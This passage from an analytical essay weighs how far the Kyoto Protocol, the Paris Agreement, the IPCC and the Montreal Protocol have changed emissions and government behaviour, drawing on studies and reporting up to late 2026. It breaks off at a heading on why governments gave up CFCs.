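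The evidence is consistent with Kyoto having cut domestic emissions by anywhere from nothing to several percent. Even the higher figure would have made little difference to the world total. Industrialised countries emitted 44 percent of the world's 31.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2009. If every one of them had emitted 7 percent less because of Kyoto, the saving would have been about 1 billion tonnes. Without the United States, which had no binding target, the saving would have been roughly 0.6 billion tonnes, about 2 percent of the world total, and leakage would have reduced it further. World emissions grew by about 9 billion tonnes between 1990 and 2009.

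### A faulty design or a hard problem

Critics of Kyoto's design say governments copied the wrong model. Prins and Rayner, whom Almer and Winkler quote, complained in 2007 that the protocol's rigid structure came from treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals, sulphur and nuclear weapons, and was "always the wrong tool for the nature of the job". The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1998 that the protocol did little to deter countries from staying out or breaking its rules. On this view, a better treaty would have given targets to the large developing countries, based targets on emissions after the Soviet collapse, and penalised countries for leaving, as the ozone treaty did by restricting trade with non-members.

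The opposite reading is that governments would not have ratified a stronger treaty. A country that cuts emissions bears the cost, but every country benefits, including those that do nothing. Winkler argues that because no authority can force governments to comply with a climate agreement, joining and complying must be in each country's own interest, which makes ambitious targets hard to get. He favours additional agreements among the largest economies but doubts that having fewer parties would make commitments stronger. Weak treaties like Kyoto are also common. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, observe that most international environmental agreements lack effective monitoring or enforcement.

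The protocol's history better supports this second reading. Canada left a treaty with a weak penalty, and a harsher one would have given it more reason to leave unless leaving was also penalized. The US Senate insisted on limits for developing countries, which refused them because they held that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. No choice of membership could have satisfied both. This does not excuse every feature of the design. If Maamoun's estimate is right, though, even weak rules had some effect. Felbermayr (2018) likewise concluded that Kyoto changed outcomes "despite lack of enforcement", as Chayes and Chayes might have predicted.

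Negotiators could have prevented hot air (Russia's spare allowances) by basing Russia's target on its emissions in 1997, and this looks like the easiest of the protocol's faults to have corrected. But the change would have removed a large part of what Russia stood to gain from the protocol, and after 2001 the protocol could not take effect without Russia.

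## The Paris Agreement and emissions since 1992

In Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried and failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover more countries. In Paris in December 2015, they let each country set its own emissions target instead of negotiating it with the others. Almost every country joined the resulting Paris Agreement.

### How the agreement works

The agreement's goal is to hold global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and must submit a new one every five years, which should go further than the one before. Many developing countries make part of their pledge conditional on foreign money, so forecasters calculate results with and without the conditional parts.

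A country must submit a pledge but has no legal duty to achieve it. On the last evening in Paris, American lawyers noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" set emission targets for their whole economies, instead of "should" as the lawyers had expected. A binding target would probably have needed the consent of the US Senate, which had opposed Kyoto. The French hosts changed the word, and Barack Obama brought the United States into the agreement without a Senate vote.

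Governments report on their emissions and progress towards their pledges every two years, and experts review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, a "global stocktake" compares all countries' combined efforts with the temperature goal, without grading individual countries. Countries face no penalty for missing a target. A committee can look into a country's failure to submit a pledge or report, but its work must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

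This is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended, with openness and help instead of sanctions. The agreement took effect in 11 months, while Kyoto took more than seven years.

### Emissions from 1992 to 2026

The world emitted 58.4 GtCO2e in 2025, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), whose latest executive summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP puts average growth at 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 percent since 2016. Working backwards from these rates gives roughly 54 GtCO2e in 2015 and roughly 37 in 1992, when governments signed the framework convention. Emissions have therefore grown by more than half since 1992, though even the 2025 figure could be off by 5.5 GtCO2e in either direction.

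Emissions grew unevenly before 2015. Using an older dataset, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated annual growth at 0.7 percent in the 1990s, when the Soviet economies collapsed; 2.1 percent in the 2000s, when China industrialised using coal; and 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 GtCO2e, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 GtCO2e.

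Emissions in 2025 were about 0.1 GtCO2e lower than in 2024, but this is not evidence of a peak, because fossil fuel emissions rose. Land-use emissions fell by about 0.5 GtCO2e, partly because wildfires burned less than in 2024, and this outweighed the rise.

Carbon dioxide alone followed the opposite pattern in 2026. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), from an international team that publishes the figures each year, projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 percent to 38.2 billion tonnes. Total carbon dioxide emissions will still rise from 42.8 to a record 43.3 billion tonnes, because peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have increased emissions from land.

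The Iran war helped cause the decline in fossil-fuel emissions by closing the Strait of Hormuz and driving up the price of oil. Emissions from oil are on course to fall by 1.9 percent, while those from coal rise by 0.6 percent. The overall decline may disappear when the estimates are revised. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range for the year from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. It also notes that the team producing the estimates has just raised its figures for past years by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, roughly double the projected fall.

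Emissions have dropped before and then recovered. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, shows falls of 3.3 percent when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5 percent during the financial crisis and 5.7 percent during the pandemic. Corinne Le Quéré, a carbon budget researcher, expects another rebound "when the oil tensions go away", according to The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

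The slower growth of the past decade is harder to dismiss as a temporary shock, but it has more than one source. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before, while fossil emissions grew by 0.9 percent a year. A good part of the slowdown therefore came from land-use emissions, which averaged about 21 percent less than in the previous decade and are much harder to measure.

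### The effectiveness score in degrees

Supporters of the agreement point to projected warming rather than to emissions so far. Under current policies, UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100. It expects 2.7°C if governments fulfil only the unconditional parts of their pledges and 2.6°C if they fulfil the conditional parts too, as Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) reports. If they also keep their long-term promises to reach net zero emissions, the projection falls to 2.1°C.

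According to UNEP, projections at the time of the Paris conference ranged from 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Helm and Sprinz's score compares the improvement a regime made with the improvement that was possible. On that score, the drop to 2.8°C can look large or small. The table takes 2°C as the best achievable outcome.

| Projection in 2015 | Projection in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0°C, the low end of UNEP's range | 2.8°C, current policies | 0.20 |
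| 3.5°C, the high end of UNEP's range | 2.8°C, current policies | 0.47 |
| 3.5°C, the high end of UNEP's range | 2.7°C, unconditional pledges | 0.53 |
| 4.0°C, a figure used in the press | 2.8°C, current policies | 0.60 |

The first two rows compare estimates that rest on different assumptions. UNEP's 2015 estimate assumed that countries would carry out the pledges they had brought to Paris, while the 2.8°C figure is based only on policies now in place. The third row compares pledges with pledges. The last uses a figure from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which reported that when governments signed the agreement, the world was on course for around 4°C.

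Part of the improvement comes from revised methods. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, and Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of that drop to a change in UNEP's calculations. Without the change, the 2025 projection would be about 2.9°C, and the score would be 0.40 instead of 0.47.

Helm and Sprinz would object to every row, because a projection made in 2015 is not a no-regime outcome. Projected warming could have fallen for reasons unrelated to Paris. If half of the fall from 3.5 to 2.8°C would have happened anyway, the no-regime figure becomes 3.15°C and the score drops to 0.30. If all of it would have happened anyway, the score is zero. The best possible outcome is also debatable. Using 1.5°C instead of 2°C lowers the score from 0.47 to 0.35.

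The score also depends on governments keeping current policies in force and making a similar effort for 75 years, until 2100. No one could observe the 2.8°C before then.

### Cheap solar power and national policy

Clean energy became much cheaper over the same period. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that between 2010 and 2024 the cost of electricity fell by about 90 percent for new solar farms and 70 percent for onshore wind, and that the cost of battery storage fell by 93 percent. More than half of the fall in solar costs came before the Paris conference.

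Government policy helped make solar panels cheap. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik traced the 97 percent fall in the cost of panels between 1980 and 2012 to technical causes, such as more efficient cells, cheaper silicon and bigger factories, and then examined what had driven each one. They attributed about 60 percent of the decline to policies that created a market for panels. Gregory Nemet's history *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) follows the technology from American laboratories to Germany, where guaranteed prices for solar power created large-scale demand, and then to Chinese factories that made panels in huge numbers.

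On this account, national subsidies rather than the climate treaties brought down costs. Germany introduced its generous solar tariffs in 2000, 15 years before Paris, and China had strong commercial reasons to support its manufacturers. The treaties may have contributed indirectly, since Germany had accepted its Kyoto target before it introduced the tariffs, and its government justified them partly by the need to limit climate change. But the target covered Germany's total emissions, and Germany could have met it more cheaply by other means.

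Clean technology now has a large effect on emissions. The Global Carbon Budget estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the increase in emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, and that half of the emissions they avoid are in China. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That is more than a quarter of all fossil emissions, so the estimate assumes that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all of that electricity. It measures how much clean electricity reduces emissions and doesn't show why countries built it.

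Statistical studies find that national climate policies reduce emissions. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, compared 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Each new climate law was associated with a 0.78 percent a year fall in emissions per unit of output in its first three years and 1.79 percent after that. They calculated that by 2016 such laws were preventing 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Governments passed most of these laws before the Paris Agreement, and countries that pass many climate laws may also differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

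Stechemesser and colleagues reached a smaller figure in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024). They searched the records of 41 countries for sudden drops in a sector's emissions that economic growth, population and weather could not explain, then checked which policies had started at about the same time. Among some 1,500 policies, they found 63 cases of large reductions, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most of these cases combined several measures, often including a carbon price. Their method misses policies that work slowly, which may partly explain the smaller total.

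Neither study tested whether the Paris Agreement caused governments to adopt the policies, and too few countries stayed out of the agreement for researchers to make the kind of comparison they made for Kyoto.

### What pledging may have changed

Growth in fossil emissions slowed before any country could have been carrying out a Paris pledge. Emissions barely grew in 2014 and 2015, as Chinese coal use levelled off. The number of countries cutting emissions did rise later. According to CSIRO, 40 countries significantly reduced their fossil emissions while their economies grew between 2016 and 2025, compared with 22 in the decade before. The agreement may have contributed to this rise, but cheaper technology would have produced the same pattern.

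There is better evidence that the agreement affected promises. Countries were due to submit new or updated pledges in 2020. That autumn, China announced that it would reach carbon neutrality by 2060, and Japan and South Korea set the same goal for 2050. In December the European Union raised its target for 2030 from a cut of 40 percent to one of at least 55 percent. Some of these governments would probably have acted anyway, but the five-year cycle gave them a deadline for announcing something. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy, policies and targets, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). UNEP is part of the UN system that runs the climate talks, so it has a stake in the agreement.

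The agreement relies on embarrassment to get governments to carry out their promises, and Tingley and Tomz tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022). In survey experiments, they told some Americans that foreign countries had criticised the United States or another country for its record under Paris. The criticism made people more supportive of complying. The effect was strongest for countries that had done part of what they promised, and a government could weaken it by offering excuses. The experiments measured opinion in only one country and do not show whether criticism leads governments to cut emissions.

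Countries can also avoid embarrassment by promising little. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj observed in a thread on UNEP's findings (2026) that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what they would reach on current trends. Downs and colleagues' warning about shallow commitments applies more strongly to Paris than to most treaties, because no other country bargains for a stronger pledge.

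Some pledges are demanding, though. UNEP found in 2025 that seven members of the G20 group of large economies were likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies and nine were likely to fall short, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Britain, Canada and Japan were among the nine. A country expected to miss its target has promised more than it was already doing, and some of its progress towards the target may be due to the promise.

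Even if every country kept its pledge, the world would still fall well short of the goal. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, which would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of 24 percent. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path would take a cut of 45 percent, and even then warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

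The agreement probably got governments to announce targets they would otherwise have set later or not at all, and some of those targets led to policy, but cheap technology and national interest explain more of the improvement in the projections. Paris may well deserve a score above zero, but the score of 0.47 includes everything that went right after 2015, whatever the cause.

### The American withdrawal

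The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. The country rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In January 2026 he announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 framework convention, which the Senate had approved. A withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after formal notice.

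The agreement imposes no penalty on a country that leaves. Biden needed only 30 days to rejoin, so a later president could return as easily, and another could leave again. The change that avoided a Senate vote in 2015 made it easy for the United States to join, but it also let Trump withdraw without asking Congress.

UNEP estimates that American policy reversals have added 0.9 GtCO2e to projected world emissions in 2030 and 1.5 in 2035, which could mean another 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming, according to Último Segundo. Most of this comes from changes in domestic policy, such as cuts to the clean-energy tax credits that Congress passed in 2022. Trump could have made those changes while remaining in the agreement. American emissions are nevertheless on course to fall by 1.3 percent in 2026, mainly because coal use has come down from an unusually high level in 2025.

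The withdrawal has also made the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would deliver look narrower. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this is largely because UNEP no longer counts the American pledge. Without that change, there has been little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges.

### The Antalya conference

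The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall agreement. The proposed "Antalya Pact" acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C, but the final draft did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected because governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023, in response to the first global stocktake, to move away from fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

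Observers disagree about who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says a small group of countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and a majority then refused a text that didn't mention them. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Both accounts can be right, because the conference decides by consensus and either group could stop the text.

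Countries still have to submit pledges and reports, because these legal obligations do not depend on a conference declaration. The same was true of obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty when its reviews failed. Countries also adopted 46 decisions in Antalya, including one to move a fund for adapting to climate change from Kyoto to the Paris Agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. About 80 countries supported a voluntary Turkish initiative to raise electricity to 35 percent of the world's energy use by 2035, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*.

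Chatterjee and Kung report that governments could not agree on guidance about the features of national pledges, on the programme meant to increase emission cuts, or on how the conference makes decisions. These failures got little attention but may matter more than the loss of the pact. The agreement can put pressure on governments only through publicity, and pledges that use different base years, gases and conditions are hard to compare. All three items go to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in 2027.

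## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments at Antalya also argued over the budget of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, set up the panel in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate change, its effects and the possible responses. In a factsheet, the IPCC calls these assessments "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning they can describe the results of different choices but do not recommend one.

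A fair test of the panel is whether governments came to accept the same account of the facts, and whether that changed any of their decisions. The panel was not given the power to cut emissions, so it makes little sense to judge it by tonnes of carbon dioxide, as one can with Kyoto.

### How a report is made

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no original research. Member governments and observer organisations, such as universities, nominate experts. Each of the three working groups, on physical science, impacts and ways to limit warming, has a bureau of senior scientists. According to Hicks and Ward, the bureau picks authors from these nominees and other experts known for their publications. The authors are unpaid. They rate the certainty of their main findings on a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent.

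Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors reply in writing to every comment, and the panel later publishes the replies (IPCC factsheet, 2024). Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, a short version for officials.

In the last stage, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors. Every government present must agree to each line, but the authors can veto text they consider inaccurate, according to Live Science. Governments can therefore remove or soften true statements, but the veto should stop them from inserting false ones. Governments give the long chapters a lighter endorsement called acceptance, agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating its wording.

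*The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these meetings, describes the summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated documents, whose sentences end up in ministers' speeches. Delegates therefore fight hardest over the most politically important text. When they approved the summary of the sixth assessment's final report in 2023, Finland wanted it to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear. The panel loses lines like this in exchange for a text that governments cannot easily disown, because their own delegates approved it.

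### The 1992 convention and net zero

IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, according to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). But negotiators can read and cite a report without doing anything differently.

In its first report, finished in August 1990, the panel said it was certain that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and that this would warm the planet, but it could not yet distinguish the warming from natural variation. That December, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, which governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

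Governments were already considering a climate treaty before the report came out, although the dates suggest that the report started the negotiations. In December 1988 the General Assembly asked the new panel to look at what a climate convention might contain. That summer the United States had suffered a severe drought, and the NASA scientist James Hansen had told Congress that warming had begun. Governments had also just agreed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Rio summit gave them a deadline for a climate treaty.

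Governments would probably have agreed on some kind of convention even without the report. The report made the problem harder to deny, but it did not persuade governments to accept much cost. According to the report, holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would take an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 percent. The convention asked industrialised countries only to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000.

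The evidence is stronger that the panel's 2018 report changed what governments did. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* found that staying at or close to that level of warming would require world carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050, when removals would balance any remaining emissions. A week after publication, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether to tighten its target, then an 80 percent cut by 2050. In May 2019 they recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June. EU leaders endorsed the same deadline that December.

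Here too, governments were already moving partly in this direction. They had requested the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement, which called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. In 2017, Sweden had legislated for net zero by 2045. School strikes were spreading across Europe, renewable energy was getting cheaper, and new Paris pledges were due in 2020. The report's clearest contribution was the date. The Paris Agreement had left governments a fifty-year range, and after 2018 many chose 2050. How far these promises lower emissions depends on whether governments keep them.

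### What makes an assessment influential

Most environmental assessments have much less effect than these two. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and David Cash studied why in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), which they edited with Nancy Dickson, and concluded that an assessment influences people who find it salient, credible and legitimate. People find it salient if it deals with a decision they face and arrives in time, credible if they think it is probably true, and legitimate if they think its authors worked fairly and considered their views and interests.

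Different audiences judge the same report differently, and improving it in one respect can harm it in another. Recruiting authors from more countries, for example, may make a report more legitimate but can also delay it. Mitchell and his colleagues also thought that influence came more from the process of making an assessment than from the finished document, because officials who help frame the questions and check the drafts have more reason to trust the answers. On this view, the IPCC's slow procedure makes sense, even though it gives governments many chances to interfere.

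### Errors and caution

The panel's best-known mistake was in its 2007 report on impacts, which gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. Glaciers that large cannot melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in the report. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

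The date appeared in one chapter of a volume of almost 1,000 pages, and the summary for policymakers did not repeat it. Even so, it damaged the panel's credibility, and the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process had worked well overall, but it called for stronger management, a policy on conflicts of interest and firmer handling of reviewers' comments. It also criticised authors who had expressed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence. The IPCC amended its procedures at meetings in Abu Dhabi and Kampala in 2011.

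Errors that understate climate risks get less attention. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to make such errors because professional norms of restraint and dispassion lead them to demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any faster flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC did not think it could estimate it. In 2013 it included an estimate, and the range rose to between 26 and 82 centimetres. The IPCC had stated the omission openly in 2007, but a planner who read only the numbers would have built too low. The scientists had set the range themselves, so governments were not to blame.

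### The American exit and the seventh assessment

On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and 65 other organisations and treaties, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The panel has no formal procedure for leaving, so a government leaves by no longer taking part. The United States had already stopped taking part. In early 2025 it missed a full meeting of the panel for the first time since 1988, and it paid nothing that year. It had provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A: What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate action* (2026).

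American scientists are still involved. An alliance of ten American institutions nominated 282 of them for the seventh assessment, and the IPCC selected 64. Folhapress' *Filantropias vão bancar cientistas dos EUA após Trump ordenar saída do painel* (2026) reports that philanthropies are paying for their travel. But NASA ended the contract for the technical support staff of the working group on limiting emissions, and dismissed the group's American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, from her post at the agency.

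The remaining governments cannot agree on when to publish. The scientists in charge proposed finishing all three main reports by September 2028, before the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake concludes that November. Governments normally approve such schedules in minutes, but they failed to agree on this one at six meetings in a row. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya were among those that wanted more time. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that governments considered in October. Under the slowest, the second and third reports would come out in April and July 2029.

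Each side can appeal to one of Mitchell and his colleagues' criteria. European governments and small island states stress salience, because without the new reports, negotiators in 2028 would have to use those from 2021 and 2022. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, stresses legitimacy, telling Reuters that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive". Poorer countries have fewer researchers to write and review drafts. Russia's economy ministry says timing the science to suit UN talks threatens the panel's independence. Supporters of the earlier dates suspect oil producers are stalling.

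The argument about inclusion is genuine but does not clearly require a delay. The least developed countries, which have the fewest experts to spare, want the reports in 2028, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports Zambia's argument that the panel could meet that date and still protect developing countries' participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving those countries more support. But the case for 2028 is also weakened by the stocktake's schedule. Its technical phase ends in June 2028, and only the first report would be ready by then under any of the four timetables. The other two could at best inform the political talks in November.

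On 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a budget of about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027. Opponents of the earlier dates had proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way after China joined the majority, a French diplomatic source said in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. Governments postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had told Carbon Brief in April that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so the opponents may already have prevented publication by then.

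Skea welcomed the budget deal as a sign of the panel's resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the official announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", and said work would continue "under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).

### Would better science produce more cooperation?

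Even a prompt and accurate report may not change each country's incentives. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied this with a game in which people in groups of ten could each contribute money towards avoiding a catastrophe. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost money. The players could discuss targets and make pledges, but the pledges were not binding.

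When players knew the threshold, groups cooperated and mostly avoided catastrophe. Not knowing how much they would lose in a catastrophe made little difference. But when players knew only the range the threshold fell in, cooperation collapsed and most groups did too little to avoid catastrophe.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Ten players will each lose €15 unless together they pay in €100, so an equal share is €10. If the other nine have paid, the tenth will pay €10 to avoid losing €15. The tenth will still pay if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, because the average is still €15.

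If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from €50 to €150, each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who pays the euro and €1.50 to the whole group. The group would gain if everyone paid more, but each player saves money by holding back, which is the usual problem in climate negotiations.

If research narrows the range to between €95 and €105, each euro lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.50 to the person who pays it, so cooperation is again in each player's own interest. In this example, that holds whenever the range is narrower than €15. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested whether such a dividing line affects real players in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups succeeded when uncertainty was below the line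 and failed when it was above.

Better science would therefore change countries' incentives only if it located the danger very precisely. In the example, every player would still do better by holding back if the range narrowed from €100 to €50. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists will never know the climate's thresholds that well, because too much about abrupt change is inherently unknown. Warnings about a threshold may still do some good, since the same two economists found in another experiment that players contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

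The players were also equals who risked small sums, while countries differ in what they emit and what they stand to lose. The game leaves out that the climate may have many thresholds and that governments learn from research which cuts are cheapest. Still, the experiment offers one reason why agreement about the danger might produce so little action.

In 2021 the IPCC's member governments, including large oil producers, approved the statement that human influence had unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Emissions are still far above their 1992 level, so shared knowledge has not been enough to reduce them. But without the panel, governments might have spent the years since 1992 disputing whether the planet was warming as well as who should pay to stop it, and emissions could have risen further.

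## Two comparison cases: ozone and biological weapons

Scientists warned governments about the ozone layer too, and governments phased out almost all the gases that were destroying it. The problem resembles climate change in that factories anywhere can release the gases, the harm is global, and poorer countries wanted help with the cost. Biological weapons are more like nuclear weapons, but the effort to control them had a worse result. The Cold War governments that only limited their nuclear weapons agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons completely, but the Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

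### How the Montreal Protocol works

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up there intact. Sunlight would then break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed that CFCs caused this "ozone hole".

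The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s. Developing countries with low CFC use had ten more years. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, so governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The protocol made such changes unusually easy because a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a substance already on the list, and the decision binds every member, even those that voted against it.

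Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, stopped exporting to them in 1993, and later banned imports of refrigerators and other goods that contained the gases.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In 1990 the industrialised countries set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. All 198 possible parties have now ratified the protocol.

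Much of the fund's money now goes to phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added them to the protocol in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports.

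### The recovery so far

Members have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol bans, according to the 2022 scientific assessment (summarised in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed*, 2026). CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. The assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

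The next full ozone assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). In a preview for governments in November 2025, its scientists reported that chlorine and bromine from the main controlled substances were still declining, but that factories were producing more of these substances as ingredients for other chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

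The ozone hole is a poor year-to-year measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air and let ozone-depleting chemicals destroy ozone for longer. At its largest, the 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, said in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak.

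Newman and his colleagues also modelled a world without controls. In that 2009 study, CFC use grew by 3 percent a year and about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. This is an extreme estimate of what would have happened without the regime, because it assumes that no government would have acted alone as skin cancer rates rose.

The choice of no-regime figure usually affects Helm and Sprinz's score, but here it hardly does. Suppose the best outcome was to end all use and countries got down to 1 percent of their original level. The score is 0.99 if use would otherwise have stayed at 100 percent, and still 0.90 if it would have dropped to 10 percent without a treaty. The score is therefore a poor measure here of how much the treaty did, since the treaty cut use by 99 percentage points in the first case and only 9 in the second.

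### Why governments gave up CFCs

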